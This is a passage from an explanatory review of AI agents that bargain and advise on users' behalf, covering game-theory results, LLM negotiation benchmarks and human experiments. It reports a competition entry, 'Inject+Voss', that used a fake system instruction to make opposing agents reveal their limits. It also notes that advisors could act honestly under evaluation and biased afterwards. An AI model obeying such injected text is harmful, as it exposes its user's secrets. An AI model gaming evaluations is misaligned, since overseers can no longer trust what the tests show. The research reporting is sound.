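In some games, both users gain when both misreport to their agents. In a heads-or-tails game with uneven stakes, one user can raise their average winnings from 1/5 to 1/3 by misreporting the stakes, but once both users misreport as well as they can, they get the same average winnings as if both had been honest. Across the types of games that Kolumbus and Nisan analyze, though, honest reporting by everyone is usually unstable, because at least one user could gain by lying.

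Their companion paper, *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021), finds that a standard result about auctions reverses when learning agents bid on users' behalf. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so people who bid for themselves can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to them. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so people have a reason to bid less than that. When learning agents do the bidding, users should tell their agents what the item is really worth to them in a first-price auction, but may gain by lying about it in a second-price one.

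To see why, suppose two agents compete in a long series of second-price auctions. One has been told that the item is worth 1, and the other that it is worth 0.5. The first agent soon wins every time. Any bid above 0.5 gives it the same result, so its bids end up spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The second agent loses whatever it bids, so nothing pushes its bids up to 0.5 and they end up spread out below it. In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulation, the winner paid about 0.27 on average, while standard theory predicts 0.5.

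A user who values the item at 0.4 always loses to a rival who values it at 0.5 if both are honest. If the user instead tells the agent that the item is worth 1, the agent always wins and pays about 0.27, for an average gain of about 0.13 per auction. Exaggerating is risky, because a rival who also exaggerates can push the price above 0.4.

In a first-price auction, the winning agent pays what it bids, so it learns to bid less. If it bids below the rival's value, the rival's agent starts to win and pushes the price back up. For a large class of learning algorithms, Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if the bidding settles down, the user with the higher value wins and pays about what the item is worth to the other user. The users are then in effect in a second-price auction, and they gain nothing by lying to their agents. This doesn't extend to every first-price format. When Kolumbus and Nisan simulated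 a first-price auction for two advertising slots, users again gained by exaggerating. Together they got 89% of the total value, and the auctioneer got 11%, compared with 31% when users were honest.

These results do not apply directly to the car buyer, who negotiates once and may use a language model that can reason about the dealer. But they show that a delegate may still leave its user with a difficult strategic problem. To work out which lie to tell it, the user must predict how both agents will behave, which an out-modeled person is poorly equipped to do. A dealership can hire someone to tune its agent's instructions, while most buyers will type in the truth. A better delegate would do the strategic reasoning itself and need only the truth from the buyer, who would then have to trust the delegate with it.

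### Trusting an advisor with a secret

Suppose a buyer is willing to pay up to $1,000 for an appliance. Without help, the buyer would pay $900. With a loyal advisor, the price would be $800. If the advisor leaks the buyer's reservation price to the seller, the seller charges the full $1,000. When the probability of a leak is q, the expected price is

800(1 − q) + 1,000q = 800 + 200q

This is less than $900 only if q is below one half. An advisor that is loyal 60% of the time is therefore still worth having if it is free. If it charges $40 per purchase, q has to be below 0.3.

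The threshold is as high as one half only because a leak costs the buyer as much as loyal advice saves, $100 compared with no advice. If a leak cost three times as much as loyal advice saved, the advisor would be worth having only when q was below one quarter. The number of leaks can also be misleading, since an advisor that is loyal on nine small purchases and leaks on the tenth may still do more harm than good if the tenth is a car. A buyer will find it hard to estimate q, because a price of $1,000 could mean either that the advisor leaked or that the seller bargained hard. Disloyalty is easier to detect with audits that test many purchases at once.

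The buyer can also describe the appliance they need but keep the $1,000 limit secret. A loyal advisor then gets the price down only to $840, and a disloyal one can push it up only to $920. The expected price is 840 + 80q dollars, which is lower than the price without an advisor when q is below three quarters. Also revealing the limit lowers the expected price only when q is below one third.

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) analyze this trade-off for medical decisions. A designer chooses which facts about patients to show an AI before it predicts who needs treatment. More information makes an aligned AI more useful and a misaligned one more harmful. They show that the best policy is to reveal facts that identify rare groups with a high need for treatment and leave all other patients indistinguishable. A car buyer could similarly mention an unusual requirement that greatly affects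 which car is suitable, such as space for a wheelchair, but withhold their income.

Users can also limit what the AI decides. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that handing over every decision to an AI is rational only if its values are almost perfectly aligned with the user's, at least when the AI and the user face the same mix of problems. Handing over particular kinds of decisions can make sense even with moderate misalignment, if the AI is sufficiently better informed or can do things that the user can't. So the buyer might let an AI that is only fairly trustworthy check a car's repair history, but not negotiate the price.

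### Choosing among biased advisors

The buyer could consult several biased advisors and let them compete, instead of finding one trustworthy advisor. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) contains the classic result. In the relevant setting, informed parties can stay silent but can't lie, because the listener can verify whatever they reveal. Gentzkow and Kamenica, who later extended this work, summarize the condition for full disclosure: whatever the truth is, at least one party must want the listener to know it. For example, if a used car has a bad gearbox, a rival seller will tell the buyer even though the owner won't.

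AI advisors can lie, and buyers can't verify everything they say. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that statements are verifiable. In its model, a user chooses an action a without knowing the state of the world y, and gets utility u(a, y). Each of k AI providers also gets utility from the user's action, Uᵢ(a, y) for provider i. Each provider first commits to a rule for how its AI will respond in any conversation, much as a company releases a trained model. The user sees the rules, talks to the AIs in the best way available and then acts. The paper studies the Nash equilibria, where no provider can gain by changing only its own rule.

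Their main assumption is that the providers' biases roughly cancel out. More precisely, there must be weights w₁, …, wₖ that are not negative and add up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

In geometric terms, the user's utility function lies within ε of the convex hull (the set of all weighted averages) of the providers' utility functions, apart from a constant shift. No single provider's utility function has to be close to the user's, and nobody has to know the weights.

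Suppose a doctor consults two AIs, one sponsored by the maker of drug A and the other by the maker of drug B. Each drug is better for half of the patients. The doctor's utility u is 1 for the right drug and 0 for the wrong one. The maker of A has utility u + b and the maker of B has u − b, where b is 0.8 if the doctor prescribes A and −0.8 if the doctor prescribes B. The average of the two makers' utilities is u, so ε is zero.

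Neither maker is trustworthy alone. The maker of A gets 0.8 when the doctor wrongly prescribes A and only 0.2 when the doctor rightly prescribes B, so without competition it would have its AI recommend A to everyone. Suppose both AIs always recommend their sponsor's drug, and the doctor, who learns nothing from either, prescribes A every time. The maker of B then gets −0.3 on average. It has a strong reason to make its AI completely honest, because the doctor would then follow that AI, raising the maker's average to 1.0.

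The same thing happens whenever the doctor makes mistakes. The makers' utilities always add up to 2u. With honest advice, each maker gets 1.0 on average, for a total of 2. If the doctor sometimes prescribes the wrong drug, the total is lower, so at least one maker gets less than 1.0 and would gain by offering honest advice. Therefore, in equilibrium, the doctor always prescribes the right drug.

Collina and colleagues prove three versions of this result. In each, V is the expected utility the user would get from a single, perfectly aligned AI.

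1. If a perfectly aligned AI could teach the user which action is best, then a user who consults all the AIs and responds optimally gets at least V − 2ε in every equilibrium.
2. The second version allows for a less skilled user, who honestly reports their current beliefs in each round and picks better actions more often than worse ones, but not always. Let B be the utility of a user who knows everything the AIs know and always chooses the best action. The user gets at least B − 2ε − r − (log m)/λ, where m is the number of possible actions and λ measures how reliably the user picks the better ones. The error r comes from imperfect communication and shrinks as conversations get longer. This version also requires the user's information and the AIs' information to overlap, so that either one is less useful once the other is known.
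3. If the user first evaluates every AI and then deals only with the best one, the user gets at least V − 2ε in every equilibrium, without any further assumption about what the user or the AIs know.

All three proofs generalize the argument about the doctor. If the user did worse than the guarantee, at least one provider would gain by switching to the rule that a perfectly aligned AI would use. The error ε counts twice, once before the switch and once after, because the weighted average only approximates the user's utility.

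The guarantee for less skilled users is much weaker in practice than it looks. The formulas in the proof imply that, if the user has two possible actions, it could take about 8 quadrillion rounds of conversation to get the AI's and the user's estimates accurate to within 0.05 with 95% probability. This is a worst-case bound, and real conversations may need far fewer rounds, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

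### When competition fails

Competition doesn't remove a bias that all the advisors share. Suppose every shopping advisor earns a commission, so that one provider has utility u + s and another has u + 2s, where s rises from 0 to a maximum S as the buyer spends more. Every weighted average of the two contains at least s, so none of them equals u. The closest fit gives all the weight to the first provider and subtracts a constant S/2, which leaves an error ε of S/2. The guarantee is then V − S. If S is as large as the difference between a good purchase and a bad one, the guarantee is worthless. For example, the advisors might compete honestly over which car suits the buyer, but none would have a reason to say that the buyer's old car will last another two years.

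A buyer whose advisors all earn commissions would benefit from adding one that earns a share of whatever the buyer saves, because their opposite biases cancel out (the average of u + s and u − s is u). Adding ten more advisors that earn commissions wouldn't help. The buyer may therefore gain more from an advisor biased toward thrift than from another that favors spending but earns a slightly smaller commission.

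The providers also have to respond to each other. Collina and colleagues show this with an example in which a judge hears a prosecutor and a defense lawyer. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty, and the lawyers' utilities add up to the judge's. Each lawyer chooses what to reveal as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge with no other information will convict. The defense lawyer calls every innocent defendant innocent, and half of the guilty ones too. The judge, who acquits when the odds are even, reaches the right verdict two-thirds of the time, which is no better than convicting everyone without hearing either lawyer. Asking two chatbots the same question may be equally useless if each maker trained its chatbot without taking the other into account.

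To test whether real biases cancel out, Collina and colleagues ran experiments with language models. In one, they told a model to rate 1,000 moral scenarios as an ordinary person would, and used its ratings as the user's preferences. They then made 100 imperfect advisors by rewording the instructions. The best weighted average of the advisors had about 52% less error than the best single advisor. In a second experiment, 100 similar advisors predicted people's average ratings of movies, and the best weighted average cut the error by 71% to 75%, depending on how the researchers restricted the weights. An unweighted average of the movie predictions did worse than the best single advisor.

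They also compared nine language models with individual people's answers to opinion surveys. A weighted combination of the models again matched people better than any one model did, on topics such as race, gender and climate.

These experiments support the idea that a combination of imperfect models can match a person better than any one of them. But most of the experiments used advisors that were all trying to match the user, which is the easiest case. Rewording the instructions produces errors in various directions, while commissions push every advisor the same way. Collina and colleagues got similar results with more varied advisors, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst and fans of different film genres, but no advisor in any of the experiments had a sponsor.

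Even if advisors' errors are random, it may take a large market for them to cancel out. The paper gives a formula for how many advisors are enough if each one's errors are independent of the others' and average zero. With 10 actions, 10 states and a 95% chance of success, 415 advisors are enough to get ε down to 0.1, though fewer may be enough. The errors of today's leading models are unlikely to be independent, because a handful of companies train them on similar data.

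In a final set of simulations, Collina and colleagues calculated equilibria for small games with up to six providers. The user never did worse than the theory guaranteed, and usually did better. In most cases, adding a second provider brought a large improvement. This is encouraging for buyers who can't consult hundreds of advisors, although the simulations assumed that providers knew exactly what they wanted and how the user would react.

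The hardest assumption for an out-modeled person to meet is that the user understands the AIs well enough to draw the right conclusions from what they say. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that this is demanding, and that finding an equilibrium can be computationally hard even in simpler games. They also note that providers may not stay committed to a fixed rule once AI agents remember past conversations and change over time. A seller's advisor could then be honest during evaluation and biased afterwards.

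The version in which the user evaluates every AI and picks one seems the most practical, because the user can leave the evaluation to someone else. The rating service planned by Consumer Reports and Stanford could test the advisors and tell buyers which one gets them the best results. Buyers wouldn't need to understand how the advisors worked, but the service would have to keep testing them after it published its ratings.

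## Simulated markets in which AI agents bargain with each other

The upgrade game assumed that a stronger agent wins its owner a bigger share. Researchers have tested this by having language models bargain with each other thousands of times. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to the car sale. The researchers collected 100 real electronic devices, vehicles and homes with their retail prices, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o estimate the wholesale cost of each to the seller. Both agents saw the retail price, but only the seller's agent saw the wholesale cost. The buyer's agent got a budget at one of five levels: 20% above retail, retail, halfway between retail and wholesale, wholesale, or 20% below wholesale.

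Each of nine models played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. With 81 pairings, 50 of the products and five budgets, there were about 20,000 negotiations of up to 30 rounds each. The models, all now well out of date, ranged from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to its o3 and included several from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba.

### The seller's model matters more

The models differed a lot in skill. o3 got the biggest discounts as a buyer and gave the smallest as a seller, although it closed relatively few deals. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 were the most profitable sellers, with 13.3 and 12 times the total profit of GPT-3.5, the weakest.

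But a better model helped sellers far more than buyers. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the best and worst buyers got discounts that differed by only 2.6 percentage points, or about $310 on a car listed at $12,000. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, the discount varied by up to 14.9 points depending on which model was selling, or about $1,790 on the same car.

Zhu and colleagues also compared 39 cases that seven pairings of models had all completed, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent. When DeepSeek-R1 was both buyer and seller, the average discount was 6.1%. Replacing the buyer with GPT-3.5 cut the discount to 3.0%, and the buyers paid about 2% more in total. Replacing the seller with GPT-3.5 instead raised the discount to 17.4%, and the sellers took in about 14% less. The paper describes this as the seller earning 14% less, but the figure compares sale prices, so a seller with a normal margin of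 25% would lose more than half of its profit. Homes dominate these totals, since the average payment was over $1.4 million.

This is discouraging for a defense that upgrades only the buyer, because a buyer with the weaker model already faces a strong seller. When the seller used DeepSeek-R1, replacing the weakest buyer with one as strong as the seller gained 3.1 points, or about $370 on the $12,000 car. That is worthwhile if the agent is cheap. The same strong buyer would have gained about 11 points by finding a seller that used GPT-3.5. So an advisor might save its principal more by looking for a dealer who concedes easily than by haggling better with a tough one.

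The asymmetry probably comes partly from how the haggling works. The price starts near the retail figure and falls only when the seller concedes, so a careless seller can give away a lot, while a careless buyer can only fail to ask for a lower price. The buyer's agent also isn't told the wholesale cost, which even a better model can't deduce.

### Newer models

Sellers also had an advantage in later simulations. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, 12 of 13 models won more of the surplus as sellers than as buyers in the deals they closed, though sellers closed slightly fewer deals. The gap was usually small, with a median of 0.037 on the benchmark's surplus score, but it reached 0.136 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) suggests one reason. In its simulated market, agents running a small GPT model sent about three times as many orders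 when selling as when buying. Sellers improved their offers only a little each time, while buyers often waited and then made larger concessions.

The best evidence from newer models on how much an upgrade would help a buyer comes from business purchasing. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A retailer's agent and a supplier's agent bargained over how many units the retailer would buy and the total payment. The supplier's cost was 30 per unit and the retail price was 60. Only the retailer's agent knew whether customer demand was high or low. The agents had ten rounds to agree, and Liang and Xu compared their deals with the equilibrium that game theory predicts.

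The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus when each side used either GPT-5.2 or the weaker GPT-5-mini. The 52% figure is an inference from Liang and Xu's finding that swapping the two models between buyer and seller changed the split by about 17 points.

| | Seller uses GPT-5-mini | Seller uses GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer uses GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| Buyer uses GPT-5.2 | about 52% | 37.9% |

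Upgrading gained the buyer about 10 points against the weaker seller but only 2.7 against the stronger one. The upgrade therefore helped least when the buyer started with a weaker model than the seller's. These results come from one pair of models from one company, so the exact numbers may not hold for other models.

The table also shows that equally matched agents don't always reach an even split. With GPT-5.2 on both sides, the buyer got well under half. When the same model played both roles, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. Across the three Qwen models, the buyer's share ranged from 53% to 91%.

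Capability was also a poor guide to which company's model would win. Against other companies' best models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept 27% of the surplus as a seller, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer. Liang and Xu contrast this with Anthropic's Project Deal, a trial with real belongings in which more capable agents got better terms. *What Makes a Sale?* (2026) simulated retail sales with six models and found that the seller with the highest overall sales wasn't the best against every buyer. Gemini 3.1 Pro sold well to easygoing buyers such as Qwen3-235B and badly to more rational ones such as GPT-5.4. A buyer who wants the best agent may therefore need to know which agent the dealer is using.

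More capable models reliably avoided bad mistakes in Liang and Xu's main experiment. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group did so in 0.6%, and the best models never did. The best models also achieved 98.9% of the possible surplus, compared with 91.0% for the weakest. A good agent may help a buyer more by avoiding a terrible deal than by winning a larger share of an ordinary one.

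### Broken budgets and revealed limits

Zhu and colleagues recorded several ways a buyer's agent can fail its principal without being disloyal. Some agents agreed to prices above the budget. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, did so 11.8% of the time, GPT-3.5 6.3%, and the stronger models less than 3%. This happened only when the budget was below the retail price, so it would mostly affect people who can't afford the listed price. Some agents also kept pushing for a discount after the seller had named a final price, until they reached the 30-round limit.

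When the budget was 20% above the retail price, several of the weaker models sometimes paid more than it. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, the seller often asked early how much the buyer could spend. The buyers' agents had instructions not to reveal this unless necessary, but many answered anyway. The seller then based its offers on that figure, and the buyer's agent accepted without objecting that the listed price was lower.

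Even a loyal agent can therefore reveal the buyer's $12,000 limit to the dealer, if it is gullible enough to answer when asked. This costs the buyer as much as a leak by a disloyal agent, so q, the probability of a leak, has to include both kinds of leak.

Even agents that kept the secret bargained less hard when they had more money. With a budget at or above retail, they tended to accept the first price that fit within it. The average discount varied by almost 9 points across budget levels. Part of that gap exists because an agent that respects a low budget can only agree to a low price. Still, the result suggests that the car buyer should tell the agent to spend at most $10,500, say, and raise the limit only if the talks fail. The buyer would then be misleading their own agent, as Kolumbus and Nisan's models predicted people would want to do.

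### What the instructions change

If instructions matter this much, two people with the same model could get quite different results. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, tested this with an international competition. Entrants wrote instructions for a negotiating agent, and every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini. Entrants could practice on the sale of a used lamp and got feedback from a trial sale of a used table. Each final agent then negotiated with every other agent over a chair sale, a lease and a job offer. The organizers scored the agents on how much value they won, how much they created for both sides, what impression they left and how quickly they finished. The 2025 paper covers about 120,000 negotiations by agents from 253 people. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the version published in the journal PNAS covers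 more than 180,000.

The researchers had a language model rate how strongly each set of instructions emphasized warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals and left better impressions. In the lease and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade concessions on different issues, warm agents also earned more points overall, mainly because fewer of their negotiations broke down. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned fewer points and dominant agents earned more. These are correlations, and people who asked for warmth may also have written better instructions in other ways.

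One entry, "The Art of the Deal", was instructed to be ruthless, and other agents often walked away from it. "Therapist 2.0" built rapport first, then used what it learned to get as much as it could, and it did well at both. The overall winner, "NegoMate", prepared before each negotiation by working out its goals, how much each issue mattered and when to walk away. A buyer could copy that approach at almost no cost.

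Another strong entry, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection. It sent the other agent what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, and promised that the answers would stay hidden. Agents that followed the instruction revealed their limits. The car buyer's agent could reveal the $12,000 secret in response to a single such message, even if it haggled well.

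Liang and Xu found that a single setting, patience, had an even larger effect. They told both agents how quickly each side's payoff would shrink with delay. At a patience of 0.4, a deal worth 100 now would be worth only 40 a round later. The patience settings accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment's design could explain in how agents split the surplus. Since a round takes seconds, a firm can instruct its agent to be far more patient than the firm is. But in the experiment both agents took both patience figures as given, and a real dealer has no reason to believe a buyer's agent that says it can wait forever.

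Limiting the conversation to numbers also changed the results. When GPT-5-mini played both sides, the limit raised the buyer's share from 41.9% to 51.3%, a much bigger gain than the buyer got from upgrading to GPT-5.2 against a strong seller. With Google's two stronger models, the results shifted in the seller's favor instead, so a buyer would have to test the effect on their own agent before relying on it.

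### How deeply current models reason

Bargaining results depend on an agent's manners, instructions and arithmetic as well as its reasoning. To isolate reasoning depth, researchers use games in which each level of reasoning leads to a different move. Zhang and Sarkar (2026) built four such games for *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, changing familiar games so that a model couldn't repeat a published answer. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B against opponents that required up to ten steps of reasoning, far more than most people manage.

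When the researchers told the models how deeply the opponent reasoned, three of them chose exactly the right move in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41% to 54%, but it was almost always within one step of the right move. Its individual steps were sound, and when it missed, it had usually stopped one step too early.

The models did much worse when they had to work out the opponent's depth from 30 of its past moves. They chose the right move in 80% to 91% of trials in one game, but in no more than 2.5% in the game most like haggling. In that game, two players each claim part of a total of 20. If the claims add up to 20 or less, each player gets what they claimed. Otherwise, the player with the smaller claim gets 80% of that claim and the other gets nothing. Against an opponent who claims 15, the best reply is to claim 14 and get 11.2, since a claim of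 5 would fit within the total but get only 5. Random choice among the 20 possible claims would be right 5% of the time, so the models did worse than chance. These results come from the clearest records of past moves that Zhang and Sarkar tested, and noisier records lowered accuracy.

These results suggest that giving a general-purpose chatbot the records of past negotiations may not be enough to make it good at reading past behavior, as the dealer's AI is supposed to be. A dealer could still analyze the records with ordinary statistics and give the chatbot the conclusions.

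Some models do adjust to an opponent during play. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had people and models play a version of rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned zero, one or two steps ahead. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three programs and led by the most against the one that reasoned two steps ahead. According to the researchers' analysis of its moves, it tended to play one step ahead of each opponent, which is what winning requires. People did this reliably only against the simplest program. But they had only three seconds per move, which probably exaggerates the gap. A DeepSeek chat model did worse than people overall, and its results got steadily worse as the programs reasoned further ahead.

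GPT-5 had no clear advantage over people in a second game, in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The older GPT-4.1 did badly at first because it shirked almost every time. When the researchers made it predict the employer's move before choosing its own, its average score rose from 18.5 to 27.8, about the same as people's. A user could ask their own advisor to predict the other side's move before recommending one.

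Older models look more rigid. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models, the family that included two of Zhu and colleagues' weak negotiators. A model's size largely determined its reasoning depth, which stayed the same from round to round. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, people gradually gave less as they saw what others did, while the models' contributions held steady or rose. The models didn't hold back even when they knew it was the last round. Conclusions from 2024 or 2025 about agents' strategic skill may therefore not apply to current agents.

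### Knowing the other side's limit

General-purpose models often fail to profit from knowing more than the other side. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), when only the seller was fully informed, the buyer got most of the surplus. The informed seller's share was 41 points lower than the buyer's with Claude Opus 4.7 and 19 points lower with GPT-5.5. When only the buyer was fully informed, the seller did better. When neither side was fully informed, three of the five models split the surplus almost evenly.

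*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) points to a possible cause. In its negotiations over several features of a deal, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 sellers with information about what the buyer cared about gave ground on those features without getting anything in return. The models seem to have used this information to please the buyer, perhaps because their makers train them to be helpful.

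This helps buyers only as long as dealers use such models without adjusting them. A dealer who notices the problem can rewrite the instructions, train the model for profit or set the price with separate software. The sellers in Zhu and colleagues' study did exploit the budgets they learned, so not every model has this weakness. The weakness would also affect the buyer's own advisor. If the advisor learned that the dealer would accept $9,000, it might still offer more to be agreeable.

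### What the simulations leave out

Most of these simulations put one buyer opposite one seller. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates larger markets, in which customers' agents search for businesses and receive proposals from the businesses' agents. Researchers can vary how many businesses an agent considers and check whether it favors those that rank higher or propose first. They can also add fake credentials, psychological persuasion and prompt injection to see which does the most damage. Larger markets matter for the car buyer because being able to go to another dealer may be the best defense against a tough one.

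Even in a larger simulated market, buyers are given their preferences in writing. A real buyer may have only a vague idea of what they would pay, and may change their mind after a test drive. A simulation that measures only the discount would count an agent as successful for saving $370 on a car the buyer turns out to dislike. *What Makes a Sale?* goes a little further by including refunds, and finds that its more emotional sellers had higher refund rates as well as higher sales.

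Simulated agents lose no real money when they exceed their budgets. If they did, a person might step in, and a company would probably add checks. Liang and Xu deliberately left out the approval rules and human sign-offs that real purchasing systems use, so a company with those safeguards should accept far fewer loss-making contracts than the weakest models they tested. They also assumed that both sides got nothing if they failed to agree, whereas a car buyer can usually go to another seller.

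The simulations also mostly leave out reputation. The competition measured the impression each agent left, but when an agent tricked one opponent, the next didn't know about it. A real dealer who tricked customers would eventually face bad reviews and perhaps a lawsuit, while an honest one might earn repeat business. But a real dealer also has records of earlier customers, which the simulated sellers lacked. The simulations may therefore exaggerate how ruthless a seller can be without hurting its business, and underestimate how much it knows about the buyer.

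## Experiments in which people bargain with AI help

In the simulations, each agent's proposals went straight to the other side. A person with an advisor may change a proposal, ignore it or never ask for one, so good advice doesn't always lead to a good offer. The main experiment on this, *Choose Your Agent*, uses a trading game that groups of people and groups of AI agents had already played separately.

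### How well people trade without help

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people play a chip-trading game in groups of three. Each player starts with 10 chips of each color. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has a private value for every other color, between $0.10 and $1.00. On each turn, one player offers chips of one color for chips of another, and the other two accept or decline. If both accept, one is chosen at random to make the trade. After nine turns, each player earns the increase in the value of their chips.

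Suppose two players both value green chips at $0.50, but the first values blue chips at $0.60 and the second values them at $0.90. The first player would lose $0.10 by swapping one blue chip for one green chip, so a player who offers only even swaps will miss the chance to trade. If the first player instead gives three blue chips for four green ones, the first player gains $0.20 and the second gains $0.70.

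People tended to propose even swaps. With three colors, they captured an average of 59% of the surplus that a planner who knew everyone's values could achieve without making anyone worse off. Groups of GPT-4o agents got 62%. Groups run by a purpose-built Bayesian program did best, with 74% to 80% depending on the number of colors. The program starts with a list of values the other players might have, rules out those that an acceptance or refusal contradicts, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. An out-modeled person can't do this, and the program beat people by at least 15 points in the three-color game.

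But each group contained only one kind of player, so nobody in this experiment faced an opponent who was better at modeling others. The 15 points measure how much a whole group gains when everyone in it models the others well, not how much one such player would take from two ordinary people. People may also turn down a lopsided trade, while the Bayesian programs accept any trade that gains them anything.

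People seem to need less help when they haggle over a single price. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), pairs of people settled at about the midpoint of the price range both sides could accept.

### Choosing between an advisor, a coach and a delegate

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu and colleagues added AI help to the chip game. Their 243 participants, in 81 groups of three, each played one game with an advisor, one with a coach and one with a delegate, in random order. All three used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions under which groups of agents captured 59.5% of the possible surplus in simulation. Players could decline the AI's help on any turn, and they couldn't see whether the others were using it. The experimenters deliberately didn't tell players that the AI played better than people.

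The table compares the three forms of help. Changes in surplus are in percentage points of the possible surplus, relative to earlier groups that had no AI.

| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of players who would choose it again | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Change in group surplus | +0.6 | +2.6 | +8.4 |
| Share of offers made with the AI | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Joint gain per accepted trade, with AI | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
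| Joint gain per accepted trade, without AI | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |

The remaining 21% of players wanted no AI. They had been less confident than the others about playing well, so overconfidence probably doesn't explain their choice. People who preferred the advisor often mentioned control, and one liked being able to get help while keeping the final say.

Only the delegate produced an increase in surplus that was statistically significant before correction, with a p-value of 0.033. Zhu and colleagues made three comparisons, which raises the odds that at least one would look significant by chance. After correction for this, the p-value is 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

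The gain per player is a third of the group's, or 2.8 points on a baseline of 17.9. About 35% of players never used the delegate to make an offer. If they gained nothing from it, the players who did use it gained about 4.3 points on average. Zhu and colleagues also report this figure but point out that it mixes the benefit of a player's own delegate with the benefit of other players' delegates.

### Whether people spoil good advice

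Zhu and colleagues attribute the advisor's poor results to a "human filter". The same model powered all three forms of help, but the advisor's and coach's ideas had to pass through a person first. After the coach commented on their draft offers, people changed them only 30.5% of the time. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they stuck with their first decision 96% of the time. People who asked the advisor for an offer edited it 29.4% of the time, and about half of those edits made the trade smaller.

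The paper's figures suggest that editing did little harm, though. Accepted trades that came from the AI were almost as valuable in advisor games as in delegate games, and there were about as many of them (158 and 160). The games differed much more in the trades that people proposed without help. Advisor games had 157 of these, with an average joint gain of 2.68, while delegate games had 186, with an average of 3.11. These unassisted trades account for almost nine-tenths of the delegate games' lead in total joint gain (the number of trades times their average gain).

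Zhu and colleagues think unassisted trades improved through a spillover, because the delegates put bolder, more valuable offers in front of everyone. Players in delegate games who never used the AI for an offer earned 21.6% more than the baseline. They also did slightly better than the players around them who used it. This result is also uncertain, with a p-value of 0.054 before correction and 0.16 after.

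Players who went without the AI in advisor games earned slightly less than the baseline, even though the AI contributed about as many good trades there as in delegate games. This suggests that good offers alone aren't enough to produce a spillover. Zhu and colleagues concede that selection may explain part of the pattern. Better bargainers may have preferred to play for themselves when the only help available was a delegate they couldn't overrule.

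People clearly often ignore advice in this game, but it is much less clear how much they lose by doing so. The AI got 59.5% of the possible surplus, only a little more than their baseline of 53.7%, so they lost fairly little by ignoring it. They might have lost a lot more by ignoring an advisor as good as the Bayesian program.

The baseline is a weak point because Zhu and colleagues took it from the earlier study instead of running new groups without AI, so a difference between the two sets of participants could look like an effect of the AI. They also give the 72 earlier groups an average of 53.7%, but Qian and colleagues report at least 54% for people in every version of the game and 59% in the three-color version. The average over all 72 groups should therefore be higher than 53.7%. Perhaps the figure covers only the hardest version, or the two papers calculate surplus differently. Compared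 with a baseline of 59%, the delegate's advantage would be about 3 points instead of 8.4.

Comparing the three forms of help with each other avoids this problem. Delegate games beat advisor games by 7.8 points and coach games by 5.8. But this comparison is skewed by time pressure, because players had only 60 seconds to make an offer and the AI took more than 10 of them to respond. Someone with an advisor then had to read the suggestion, think about it and perhaps edit it before time ran out, while a delegate made the trade itself. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this probably discouraged people from using the advisor and the coach. The result may therefore not apply to slower negotiations such as buying a car, where the buyer can usually think about an advisor's suggestion overnight.

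The experiment also doesn't test whether an advisor protects a weak party from a strong one, because everyone in a group had access to the same help and the main result is the group's total surplus. In the car sale, the total surplus is the same at any price both sides would accept, and the buyer wants a larger share of it. A delegate good at finding trades that suit both sides would help with a delivery date or a warranty, but it might not get the buyer a better price.

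People's caution may also have benefits that a single session can't measure. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an even swap signals fairness and builds trust, which would matter to people who expect to deal with each other again. They propose a compromise between the advisor and the delegate: the AI prepares an offer and sends it after a short delay unless the user stops it. This could keep most of the delegate's speed, though a user who felt obliged to check every offer would lose much of that benefit.

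### When the other side knows it is dealing with an AI

Players in *Choose Your Agent* didn't know which offers came from an AI. People may be less generous when they do know. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) tested this with 2,234 people. Groups of three had to divide 12 points, and any two players could make a deal that left out the third. Each player's screen labeled the other two as human or AI, but all the players were human. Nobody knew their own label.

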